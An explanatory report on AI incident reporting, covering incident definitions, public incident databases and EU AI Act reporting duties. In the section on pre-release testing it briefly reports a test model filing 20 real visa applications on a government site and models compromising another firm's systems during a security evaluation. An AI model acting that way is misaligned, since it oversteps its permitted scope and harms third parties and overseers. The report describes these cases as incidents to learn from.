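# AI incident reporting and the role of national AI safety institutes in international safety standards

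## What an AI incident is and how a reporting regime works

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Some definitions also include events that nearly did. An incident reporting regime is the set of rules and channels for reporting such events to those who can act on them, whether the company behind the system, a government office or the public. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have worked under such regimes for decades, but regimes for AI are new. In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identified only China and the European Union as having reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that serve many purposes. By that November, Wei and Heim had added California and South Korea.

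People who write technical standards for AI need evidence of how systems fail, and incident reports are one source of it. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI and are among the few public bodies with staff who can interpret a report from a leading developer. Most states have no leading developer and must look for other ways to influence the standards.

### Why testing before release is not enough

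Developers already test their models before release using evaluations, which are set tasks with scored results, and red teams, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that such tests cover the failures somebody has anticipated, under controlled conditions. After release, strangers attack the system in new ways and customers use it for tasks the developer never considered. The model may also behave in ways that no test revealed.

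Wei and Heim give a more pessimistic reason based on normal accident theory, according to which a complex enough system will eventually have serious accidents. If this is true of AI, checks before release can reduce failures but not eliminate them. Applying the theory to software is an argument by analogy, but the range of uses of a general-purpose model makes the analogy fairly natural.

Automated monitoring after release misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. When a harm affects many users slightly, the company may never notice it unless they complain.

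Events in 2026 showed that testing an AI model can itself cause incidents outside the test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that once this case was known, similar cases that nobody had previously found or disclosed soon came to light at other firms. This is a direct argument for reporting, since a developer who hears of someone else's failure knows what to look for.

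### Incident, hazard and near miss

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published definitions in 2024 that several later frameworks have built on. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of them, in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system causes one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

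- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has almost the same definition, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda expressly count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards. They also grade incidents by severity. A serious incident involves death, serious injury or comparably grave harm of the other kinds. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

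The AI Incident Database is a public archive of documents about AI harms. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record what sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. An AI system is implicated if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it.

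The AI Incident Database's editors classify an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, they count it as near harm. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, they usually do not, because the safeguard was part of the system. They classify dangers that have not yet produced an event separately, as "issues". The database gives the example of research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software, a real weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

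The two definitions differ more because of their purposes than because their writers were unaware of each other's work. Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the database's guide, also sat on the OECD working group, as did a colleague, according to the Digital Safety Research Institute, where both worked. Including near misses in an archive requires extra editing, while including them in a law puts a duty on companies, with penalties behind it. Sidhu and colleagues find that the main division in the field is between definitions written for policy, such as those of the OECD and the EU AI Act, which mostly require harm that has happened, and broader ones, which include events that only risked it. California's statute doesn't fit neatly into either group, since it covers some deception by a model before any harm has followed.

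The argument for counting near misses is that they are common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 per cent did minor or temporary harm and less than 1 per cent did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Studying only the harmful events therefore leaves out most of the data. Whether AI failures follow similar proportions is unknown, and will stay unknown for a while, because there is no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. The argument against counting them is that companies have to write the reports, officials have to read them, and a low reporting threshold can make the important ones hard to find.

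The OECD's wording does not settle this dispute. Each government can still require reports of hazards as well as incidents. But a legislator who borrows only the definition of "incident" leaves out near misses, perhaps unintentionally.

### Seven choices in designing a regime

Once an incident has been defined, someone still has to decide who reports it, to whom and with what result. Wei and Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, studied reporting in nine industries, including dams, pesticides and nuclear power, and sorted these decisions into seven types.

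| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable for them |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies or outside experts report; a company, a private database or a government receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Whether harm has occurred | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm event |
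| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential (a few trusted people know the reporter's name) or anonymous |
| What happens after a report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, an audit or investigation, or regulatory action |

A reporting regime's goal constrains most of its other features. Learning from incidents requires people to admit mistakes, which they will not readily do if the report goes to an agency that can fine them, but a regime meant for accountability needs such an agency. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare in practice, and suggest that a government that wants both may have to build two systems. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while bodies without the power to punish tend to run those meant for learning.

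People also report problems to whoever is nearest. In a European Commission poll of consumers who reported faulty products, 81 per cent had told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent the manufacturer and only 10 per cent a government agency. An AI regime that collected reports only from model developers would miss much of what people report to the businesses deploying the models. A regime can draw on many sources, as American pesticide reporting does with farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several federal agencies.

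The type of incident affects what is safe to share. Publicizing a safety hazard helps others avoid it, but publicizing the details of a security flaw helps attackers. Most existing safety systems were designed to deal with physical injury and are poorly suited to rights violations, such as discrimination by an automated system.

Mandates in other industries generally cover severe harm and leave near misses to voluntary channels. Vague mandates encourage evasion. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the faults the regulator had identified. Fear also discourages voluntary reporting. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Anonymity eases some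 of that fear but makes it hard for investigators to ask follow-up questions.

Proposals for AI incident reporting have often skipped these decisions. Of the 30 articles Wei and Heim examined, three addressed all seven. Twenty-one did not discuss the reporter's anonymity, and 14 did not discuss what should happen after a report is received.

### From detection to correction: an invented case

In a hypothetical case, a hospital gives its ward staff a chatbot, built on another company's general-purpose model, that answers questions about drugs. On Tuesday a junior doctor asks for the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys, and the chatbot gives the dose for healthy kidneys. The doctor copies it into the prescription. A nurse who is about to give the injection remembers the patient's kidney results and stops. On Friday the chatbot makes the same error on another ward. Nobody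 catches it, and the patient bleeds badly enough to need intensive care.

The first step is detection, which is difficult. Automatic filters look for forbidden content, so they can miss a wrong dose, which looks much like a right one. On Tuesday only the nurse and perhaps the doctor know that anything happened. Everyone can see the bleeding on Friday, but nobody will connect it with the chatbot until someone asks where the dose came from. The hospital also has to keep the question, the answer, the version of the model and any recent change to its settings as evidence.

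Someone then has to decide whether there is anything to report, which depends on how an incident is defined. The table also includes the period before either event, when the flaw existed but no doctor had yet asked the question.

| Definition | Flaw exists, nobody has asked | Nurse stops the dose | Patient is injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Hazard | Hazard | Incident, and a serious one if the harm is serious |
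| AI Incident Database | Issue | Incident (near harm) | Incident |
| Wei and Heim | Hazard; a hazardous situation once the chatbot is in use | Incident (near miss) | Incident (harm event) |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the harm to health is serious |

California's definition, which concerns catastrophic risk, stolen models and loss of control, would cover neither Tuesday nor Friday.

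The database's classification of Tuesday is less certain than it looks in the table. Atherton and McGregor's closest example is a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster with a cloned voice, which counts as near harm. The nurse's case looks similar, but their notion of an AI system can include human operators and the surrounding workflow. If the hospital had introduced the chatbot on condition that a nurse check every dose against the patient's results, an editor could treat her as a built-in safeguard that worked, and Tuesday would no longer be an incident. It would also not be an incident if the doctor had disbelieved the chatbot and written nothing down, because a wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually only an issue. The editors work from public documents, so neither day would appear in the database without a news story, court filing or similar record.

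The Tuesday and Friday failures share a cause, and whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The answer affects every statistic drawn from the reports.

Investigation means finding out why the dose was wrong. Sidhu and colleagues describe a method for AI agents that separates faults in the system (such as its training data), faults in its context (the tools and information it had), and errors of reasoning (such as misreading a request). In this case, the model may never have learned that the drug needs a lower dose when kidneys fail, the hospital's software may not have passed on the kidney results, or the model may have received the results but failed to use them. Each cause requires a different repair, sometimes by a different company, and an investigator without access to the logs can do little more than guess which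 one it was.

AI systems are often harder to correct than ordinary software. Wei and Heim note that a developer can often patch a security hole, while unsafe behaviour may be hard to remove from the model itself. The hospital might block dosing answers unless the doctor has entered kidney results, and the developer might add such cases to its tests. Other hospitals with the same chatbot benefit only if someone tells them. If the nurse had reported the problem on Tuesday and the report had reached someone with authority to switch off the dosing function, Friday's patient might have escaped injury, but many reporting systems would have taken longer than three days.

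*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), finds that current rules do not reliably ensure that incidents are reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety across the industry.

### Institutes, standards bodies and standards

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and advises on its safety. Names vary, and Britain's, for example, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. But the work requires people who can examine a frontier model and judge a developer's account of what the model did.

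A standards body is an organisation that brings experts together to agree on and publish technical standards. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies.

A technical standard is a published document that sets out agreed terms, requirements or methods, so that a buyer in one country and a supplier in another can mean the same thing by "tested". ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

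Incident reports can inform such documents. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* argues that policymakers who know which incidents occur, and how often, can write better regulations and guidelines. In the invented hospital case, one report would prove little, but forty from different hospitals, all involving patients with failing kidneys, would give a standards committee good grounds to require such patients in the tests for any medical chatbot and to specify which logs a hospital must keep. The reports would have to be comparable, however. If some hospitals report only injuries and others include every dose that a nurse stopped, the committee cannot tell whether one chatbot is more dangerous or just more closely monitored. A standard for the reports themselves may therefore have to come first.

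Evidence that a particular report has changed a standard is harder to find. In October 2026, the month Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced AI. Hoefer presents the two events together, but agencies seldom write such guidance in a few weeks, so the disclosure may have had little influence on it.

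## Public databases of AI incidents

A few researchers were collecting news reports of AI failures before governments began to write reporting rules for general-purpose AI. People who study large numbers of these failures now rely mostly on four public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the MIT AI Incident Tracker.

### Who runs them and what they hold

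Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he recalls that companies were repeating one another's mistakes and nobody kept a shared record of them. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit he helped found, runs the database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether to enter it. The editors also do much of the searching for incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka found in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that most submitters had sent one report, a handful had sent hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors.

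Some entries come from first-hand notices. In mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database's home page featured a Japanese city's announcement that an autonomous bus had hit a stone wall, and a New York medical school's notice to patients that a research study had used some of their health information without authorization. By then, incident numbers had reached at least 1,828. An incident can have several reports, and *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) put the number of reports at over 5,000 in January 2026.

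The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, which Charlie Pownall founded in 2019, has a wider remit, as its name suggests. It also draws mainly on news and trade media, and its editors review submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers events that caused or could have caused harm, but only if the event "becomes public". Richards and colleagues report that the repository held hundreds of incidents in May 2025.

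Software selects the entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An OECD expert group started the project with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news comes from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. In early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, up from about 19,270 two weeks earlier.

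That is more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total, partly because the monitor includes events that the database's editors would not count as incidents. The hazards it listed for early December included an investor's warning that AI could cause human extinction, Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot and Tesla's goal of worldwide autonomous driving by 2027. Using the monitor's total as a count of harms therefore overstates them, perhaps by a lot.

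The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own. Simon Mylius, then a fellow at GovAI, described the first version in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). It used a language model to sort the reports by type of risk and severity of harm. The tracker covered 1,600 incidents in November 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Because the tracker and the database use the same reports, a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

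### From news story to database entry

One of the AI Incident Database's earliest entries concerns an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one news headline, 54 workers were treated and one was in critical condition; the report attributed the accident to "an automated machine". According to another headline, 24 workers went to hospital because of a robot. Someone who read only the headlines might think they described two different accidents.

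When the second article arrives, an editor checks that it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, then searches the existing entries for the same event. The place, the company and the can of repellent all match, so the editor attaches the article to the existing incident. If there were no match, the editor would create a new incident with its own number, title and short description. The entry also names the system's developer, its deployer (the organisation using it) and the people harmed, so far as the reports identify them. As of March 2025, each incident had between 1 and 58 reports attached.

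The OECD has used a more automated process since November 2024:

1. Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into an "event", and the monitor retrieves those with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
3. The models then classify each article from its own text, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
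4. Another model writes the title, summary and other details, such as the country and type of harm, from three articles in different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it does not, the event becomes a new entry.

The monitor gathers articles on an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later coverage will probably become a separate event, so a trial or an official finding months afterwards could add a second entry for the same harm. Duplicates also occur within the four days. On 4 December 2026 the monitor had two entries about the same fall in Bitcoin's price, which investors' fears of AI code-breaking had helped cause.

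The labels can also depart from the OECD's definitions, under which a near miss is a hazard rather than an incident. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from paying a fraudster who had sent him AI-generated photographs. The model wrote that nobody had lost money but still labelled the case an incident. The OECD does not verify the news reports and warns users to expect errors.

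### Automating the grouping

Matching reports to incidents by hand takes time, and the AI Incident Database's editors have more reports to match each year. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could give editors a shortlist of likely matches, using an October 2024 copy of the database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports.

Their software converts the title and description of each report and incident into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. It then ranks the incidents by their cosine similarity to the report, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers used 75 per cent of the data to train the models, half of the rest to tune them, and the remaining 475 cases to test them. They also tried older methods that match words, and models that read a report and an incident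 together.

| Method | Correct incident in the top three |
|---|---|
| Word matching | 58.4% |
| Word matching with machine-written search queries added | 70.4% |
| Models that read both texts together | 51.3% and 66.6% |
| Models that compare vectors | 97.4% to 98.2% |

The best model missed the right incident in roughly nine of the 475 cases. Its accuracy fell to 77.2 per cent when it used titles alone. In another experiment, Russo and colleagues added training reports in date order, and top-three accuracy rose from 92.1 to 95.3 per cent, with a dip to 88.3 per cent in between.

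These results are good enough to save editors a lot of searching. But editors also have to decide whether a new article belongs to any existing incident, and the experiment did not test this because every report in it belonged to an incident already in the database. The researchers also did not try the software in the editors' daily work.

### Classifying an incident

Four classification schemes are in common use. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by harm. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers technical causes. The other two come from MIT's catalogue of AI risks, and the MIT tracker uses both. The table shows how an editor might apply each scheme to the warehouse accident.

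| Scheme | What the editor records | Warehouse accident |
|---|---|---|
| CSET harm framework | Whether the harm is tangible, whether it has happened yet, and its kind | Tangible harm to physical health, which has happened |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure, each marked "known" or "potential" | Purpose: moving goods (known). Technology and cause: guesses at best, so "potential" |
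| MIT causal taxonomy | Whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it came before or after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | One of seven areas of risk, with 24 subdivisions | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

The AI Incident Database hosts all four schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that none had been applied to every incident. In September 2024, 214 incidents had labels under the CSET scheme, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The MIT tracker has labeled many more incidents by using a language model to do the labeling.

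Editors can classify the same incident differently even when they use the same scheme. Suppose police arrest an innocent man after facial recognition software matches him to a suspect. One editor might record the AI as the cause because it produced the false match, while another might record the officer who relied on it. If the software is less accurate for people of the man's ethnicity, editors could file the case under discrimination or system failure. News stories seldom contain enough detail to settle either question.

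For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified the same ten incidents, using the same reports and instructions. Their agreement scored 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU AI Act, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

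The reviewers then settled their differences, and the team compared eight language models with the agreed answers. On the EU risk level, four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less often than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the agreed answers on all five sets of labels at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. This is limited evidence, because the team had revised the instructions using the same ten incidents, and matching two people who often disagree about severity is not a demanding test. The team plans a larger study with incidents held back for checking.

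### What the collections show

The clearest trend in the MIT tracker is towards deliberate misuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that between 2021 and 2025, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation grew as a share of each year's incidents, while failures from a lack of capability or robustness shrank. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes. Some gained coverage relative to the rest, some lost it and others were covered intermittently.

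To study who takes responsibility after an AI system does harm, Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AI Incident Database held on 10 March 2025. Members of the public going about unavoidable business, such as walking down a street or crossing a border, suffered harm in 39 per cent of incidents, users in 35 per cent and vulnerable people in 34 per cent, with some overlap. In almost 45 per cent of incidents, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system. In 9.4 per cent, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and four-fifths of those cases involved deepfakes.

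Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports containing a public response from the developer or deployer. They hoped that companies would explain what had gone wrong, as software makers do when they disclose security flaws. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports, covering 48 incidents, and judged that only five met the database's definition of a response. None of the five had enough technical detail for another developer to learn from. Many of the others were reactions from victims or politicians, or statements that journalists had obtained from a company. For example, after an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its maker had advertised, a spokesperson said customers could adjust it.

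Richards and colleagues also concluded that knowing who is responsible does not make a response more likely. Incidents with a single developer and deployer made up 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of the incidents with tagged responses. Those with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4 per cent of the database and 29 per cent of the incidents with responses. The first gap amounts to about six incidents. The second mostly reflects public anger, because no responsible party had been identified who could respond. It is some evidence of what happens after harm, but poor evidence of how companies behave.

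The case studies are more persuasive. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, the company promised improvements in a blog post. After a later incident that harmed another organisation, Microsoft opened a formal inquiry within a month. Large companies gave users a substantial answer mainly when a regulator or an existing law forced them to.

### Why the counts are not rates

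A rate needs a denominator. Road safety officials can divide crashes by miles driven, but the AI databases have no figure for how often people use the systems. The number of entries depends on four things multiplied together:

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms that the press reports × share of reported harms that editors enter

If entries double, any of the four factors may have doubled. Suppose a chatbot has one million users one year and two million the next, and nothing else changes. The database will gain twice as many entries about the chatbot in the second year, even though each conversation is as safe as before.

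The OECD has tried dividing the number of incidents by the number of AI-related news events, which corrects for the growth of AI journalism. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, an OECD talk on the monitor's data, shows the number of incidents rising while their share of AI news stays stable. By December 2026, the monitor's website reported that the share had fallen. This share is still not a rate of harm, because it can fall when newspapers print more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if the amount of harm stays the same.

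Press coverage is also skewed toward surprising or controversial events, and Richards and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database takes almost all its reports from English-language media. An editor's choice of what to search for can also affect the counts. The database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, against 108 in the three months to January, according to Atherton's regular summaries. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated media around an election there led him to search the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Incidents can also enter the database years after they happen, as with a wrongful arrest from 2021 that appears in the same batch.

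Failures that companies keep to themselves do not appear in public databases. McGregor attributes this silence largely to liability. Engineers need a frank written account of a failure to prevent the next one, but people who sue the company may be able to obtain that account and use it in court. Many companies therefore keep complaints and bug reports instead, which serve some of the same purposes without labeling anything a harm. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would share their incident data, but after eight years he concedes that they have not done so on the scale he wanted.

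The loss is greatest for anyone who wants to know why a system failed. Richards and colleagues give an example of what better material allows. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, official investigators published enough detail for a researcher to identify 24 sources of risk. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation for a US government workshop, includes proposals for a mandatory federal repository of first-hand reports and a channel for engineers to report anonymously. Another proposal is to register AI systems before anything goes wrong. If the register also recorded how much people used each system, it could supply part of the missing usage data needed to calculate incident rates.

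### What the counts can still do

Defenders can reply that much of the databases' value does not depend on rates. Sidhu and colleagues argue that public records put pressure on companies to monitor their systems well. A single case can also prompt legislators to act. In 2023, after fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school came to light, one victim and her mother campaigned for new laws. The state committed to drafting a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill.

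But pressure does not work equally well on everyone. When government agencies had harmed the public, sometimes through wrongful arrest, Richards and colleagues found only one response. Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, so it is hard to attribute the change to publicity.

One well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen, and a cluster of similar incidents shows that it recurs. Atherton's batch for May to July 2026 includes 19 incidents of errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, many of them invented citations in court papers. A judge can require lawyers to check their citations without knowing what fraction of filings contain false ones, and a standards committee can likewise require tests for a known failure without knowing how often it occurs. But the committee would need rates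 to decide which of two failures should get more of a limited testing budget, or to find out whether its standard had reduced harm.

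## European Union rules on reporting serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risks, requires some companies to report failures to public authorities, whereas public databases depend mostly on what journalists find out. Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and most of these reports go to national regulators. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Developers of these models report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Article 55 duty began in August 2025, but the high-risk duty will have little practical effect before December 2027.

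### The definition of a serious incident

Both articles use the term "serious incident". The Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
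- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss does not qualify as a serious incident. Deciding whether actual harm is "serious" takes a lot of judgement, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warned that authorities would find it hard to apply the threshold uniformly. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September but does not appear to have finalised it.

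The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers only high-risk systems, but it gives a detailed official reading of the definition of a serious incident. Serious harm to health includes harm that puts someone in hospital or prolongs a stay there, and medical treatment needed to prevent a life-threatening injury. In the invented hospital case, if the nurse had noticed the wrong dose just after giving it and doctors had reversed the drug in time, the event could count as a serious incident even though the patient never bled.

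The test for infrastructure is stricter, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The draft's examples include patient records that nobody can reconstruct and a power substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that engineers fix after a week would probably fail this test, although any deaths it caused would count separately. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price.

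The draft covers fewer breaches of fundamental rights than the Act does. The Act does not require a breach to be serious, so read literally, it would make even one unlawful rejection by a recruitment system reportable. The draft covers only significant, large-scale interference with rights, because authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That aim is sensible, but the draft also lists one person's wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm, which is hard to reconcile with a large-scale test.

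An AI system can cause harm indirectly, through a human decision. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the software counts as a cause as long as the harm would probably not have happened without the error. The draft excludes harm that results from users' own unexpected mistakes.

### Reporting a high-risk system

The duty to report falls mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The consolidated law on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires the provider to report to the national product regulator, called the market surveillance authority, in each member state where the incident occurred. It must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

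There are also final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Kind of serious incident | Deadline | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Control software wrecks a substation |
| Widespread infringement, which harms people's shared interests across several member states | 2 days | Recruitment software rejects applicants by ethnicity in three countries at once |
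| Death | 10 days | A triage system marks a dying patient as low risk |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days | The same triage error leads to a long hospital stay |

A provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and send the rest later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The draft guidance applies this to updating software, overwriting training data and changing log files. The rule requires notice rather than permission, so developers can still patch a fault within hours. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission immediately.

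Deployers often see the harm first. Under the draft, a deployer must inform the provider within 24 hours, and must also tell the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. A small employer could then have to investigate recruitment software without access to its training data or logs.

Along with the draft, the European Commission released a form titled *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). Providers use it to report the system's software version and intended purpose, what went wrong and its effects, the estimated number of users affected, and any corrective action. In the final report, they must give possible root causes and state whether they have reviewed their risk assessment. A provider that reports early and later decides the incident was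 not reportable can close the case by explaining why. Filing the form is not an admission that the system failed or caused the harm.

The form has no separate field for the general-purpose model behind a system. If ten companies built products on the same model and all ten products failed in the same way, officials would have to find the connection in the written descriptions. A field for the model's name would help a committee write a test for that failure.

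### When the high-risk duty begins

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

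The Omnibus does not list Article 73 among the provisions it postpones, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But it does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those apply, providers have no high-risk systems to report on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) likewise gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for high-risk systems, but does not discuss Article 73.

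Some systems may remain exempt from the duty for much longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could buy recruitment software in 2028 that its maker first sold in 2027, and the maker would not have to report serious incidents under Article 73 unless the design had changed significantly. Most software changes often, so how many systems remain exempt depends on which changes regulators consider significant. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

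The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it will generally report to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. The AI Office will also receive reports on high-risk systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and systems provided by the police.

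### Overlap with other EU laws

Other laws already require reports of many of the same failures. To limit duplication, Article 73 requires providers of Annex III systems to report only breaches of fundamental rights if they have equivalent reporting obligations elsewhere in EU law. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices. If the hospital's drug chatbot counted as a medical device, its maker would report the patient's bleeding under device law and would not have to file an Article 73 report, even though the injury fits the definition of a serious incident.

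The draft guidance applies this exception to infrastructure operators covered by the Critical Entities Resilience Directive or NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, and to financial firms covered by the Digital Operational Resilience Act. It gives the example of software that decides which districts lose electricity during a shortage. If the software systematically cuts off poorer areas, the discrimination is reportable under the AI Act, while an ordinary blackout is reported to the regulators under the other laws.

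Under this reading, the two-day deadline for infrastructure would rarely apply, since most of the systems it seems designed for would be exempt. The law's wording allows a narrower exception, which depends on whether the *provider* has an equivalent duty. A software company that sells to a power grid may have none. The draft is also inconsistent. Under another passage, providers are to treat a customer's NIS2 report of severe disruption as a serious incident if their system caused the disruption and it is irreversible.

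In other cases a company may have to report twice. A leak of personal data can require a separate report under data protection law, and the maker of a lift or toy may have to report under both product law and the AI Act. Article 73 does not cover AI in cars or aircraft. The Omnibus also removed machinery from its scope, but the Commission must add similar requirements to machinery law by August 2028. According to the draft, further guidance will follow on how these duties fit together. The Commission also asks providers on its form whether they have already reported the incident under another law.

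A full count of serious AI failures in Europe will require reports from several regulators, whose forms may not record whether AI was involved.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models as posing such risk. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of these models to track and document serious incidents. Providers must report the incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days.

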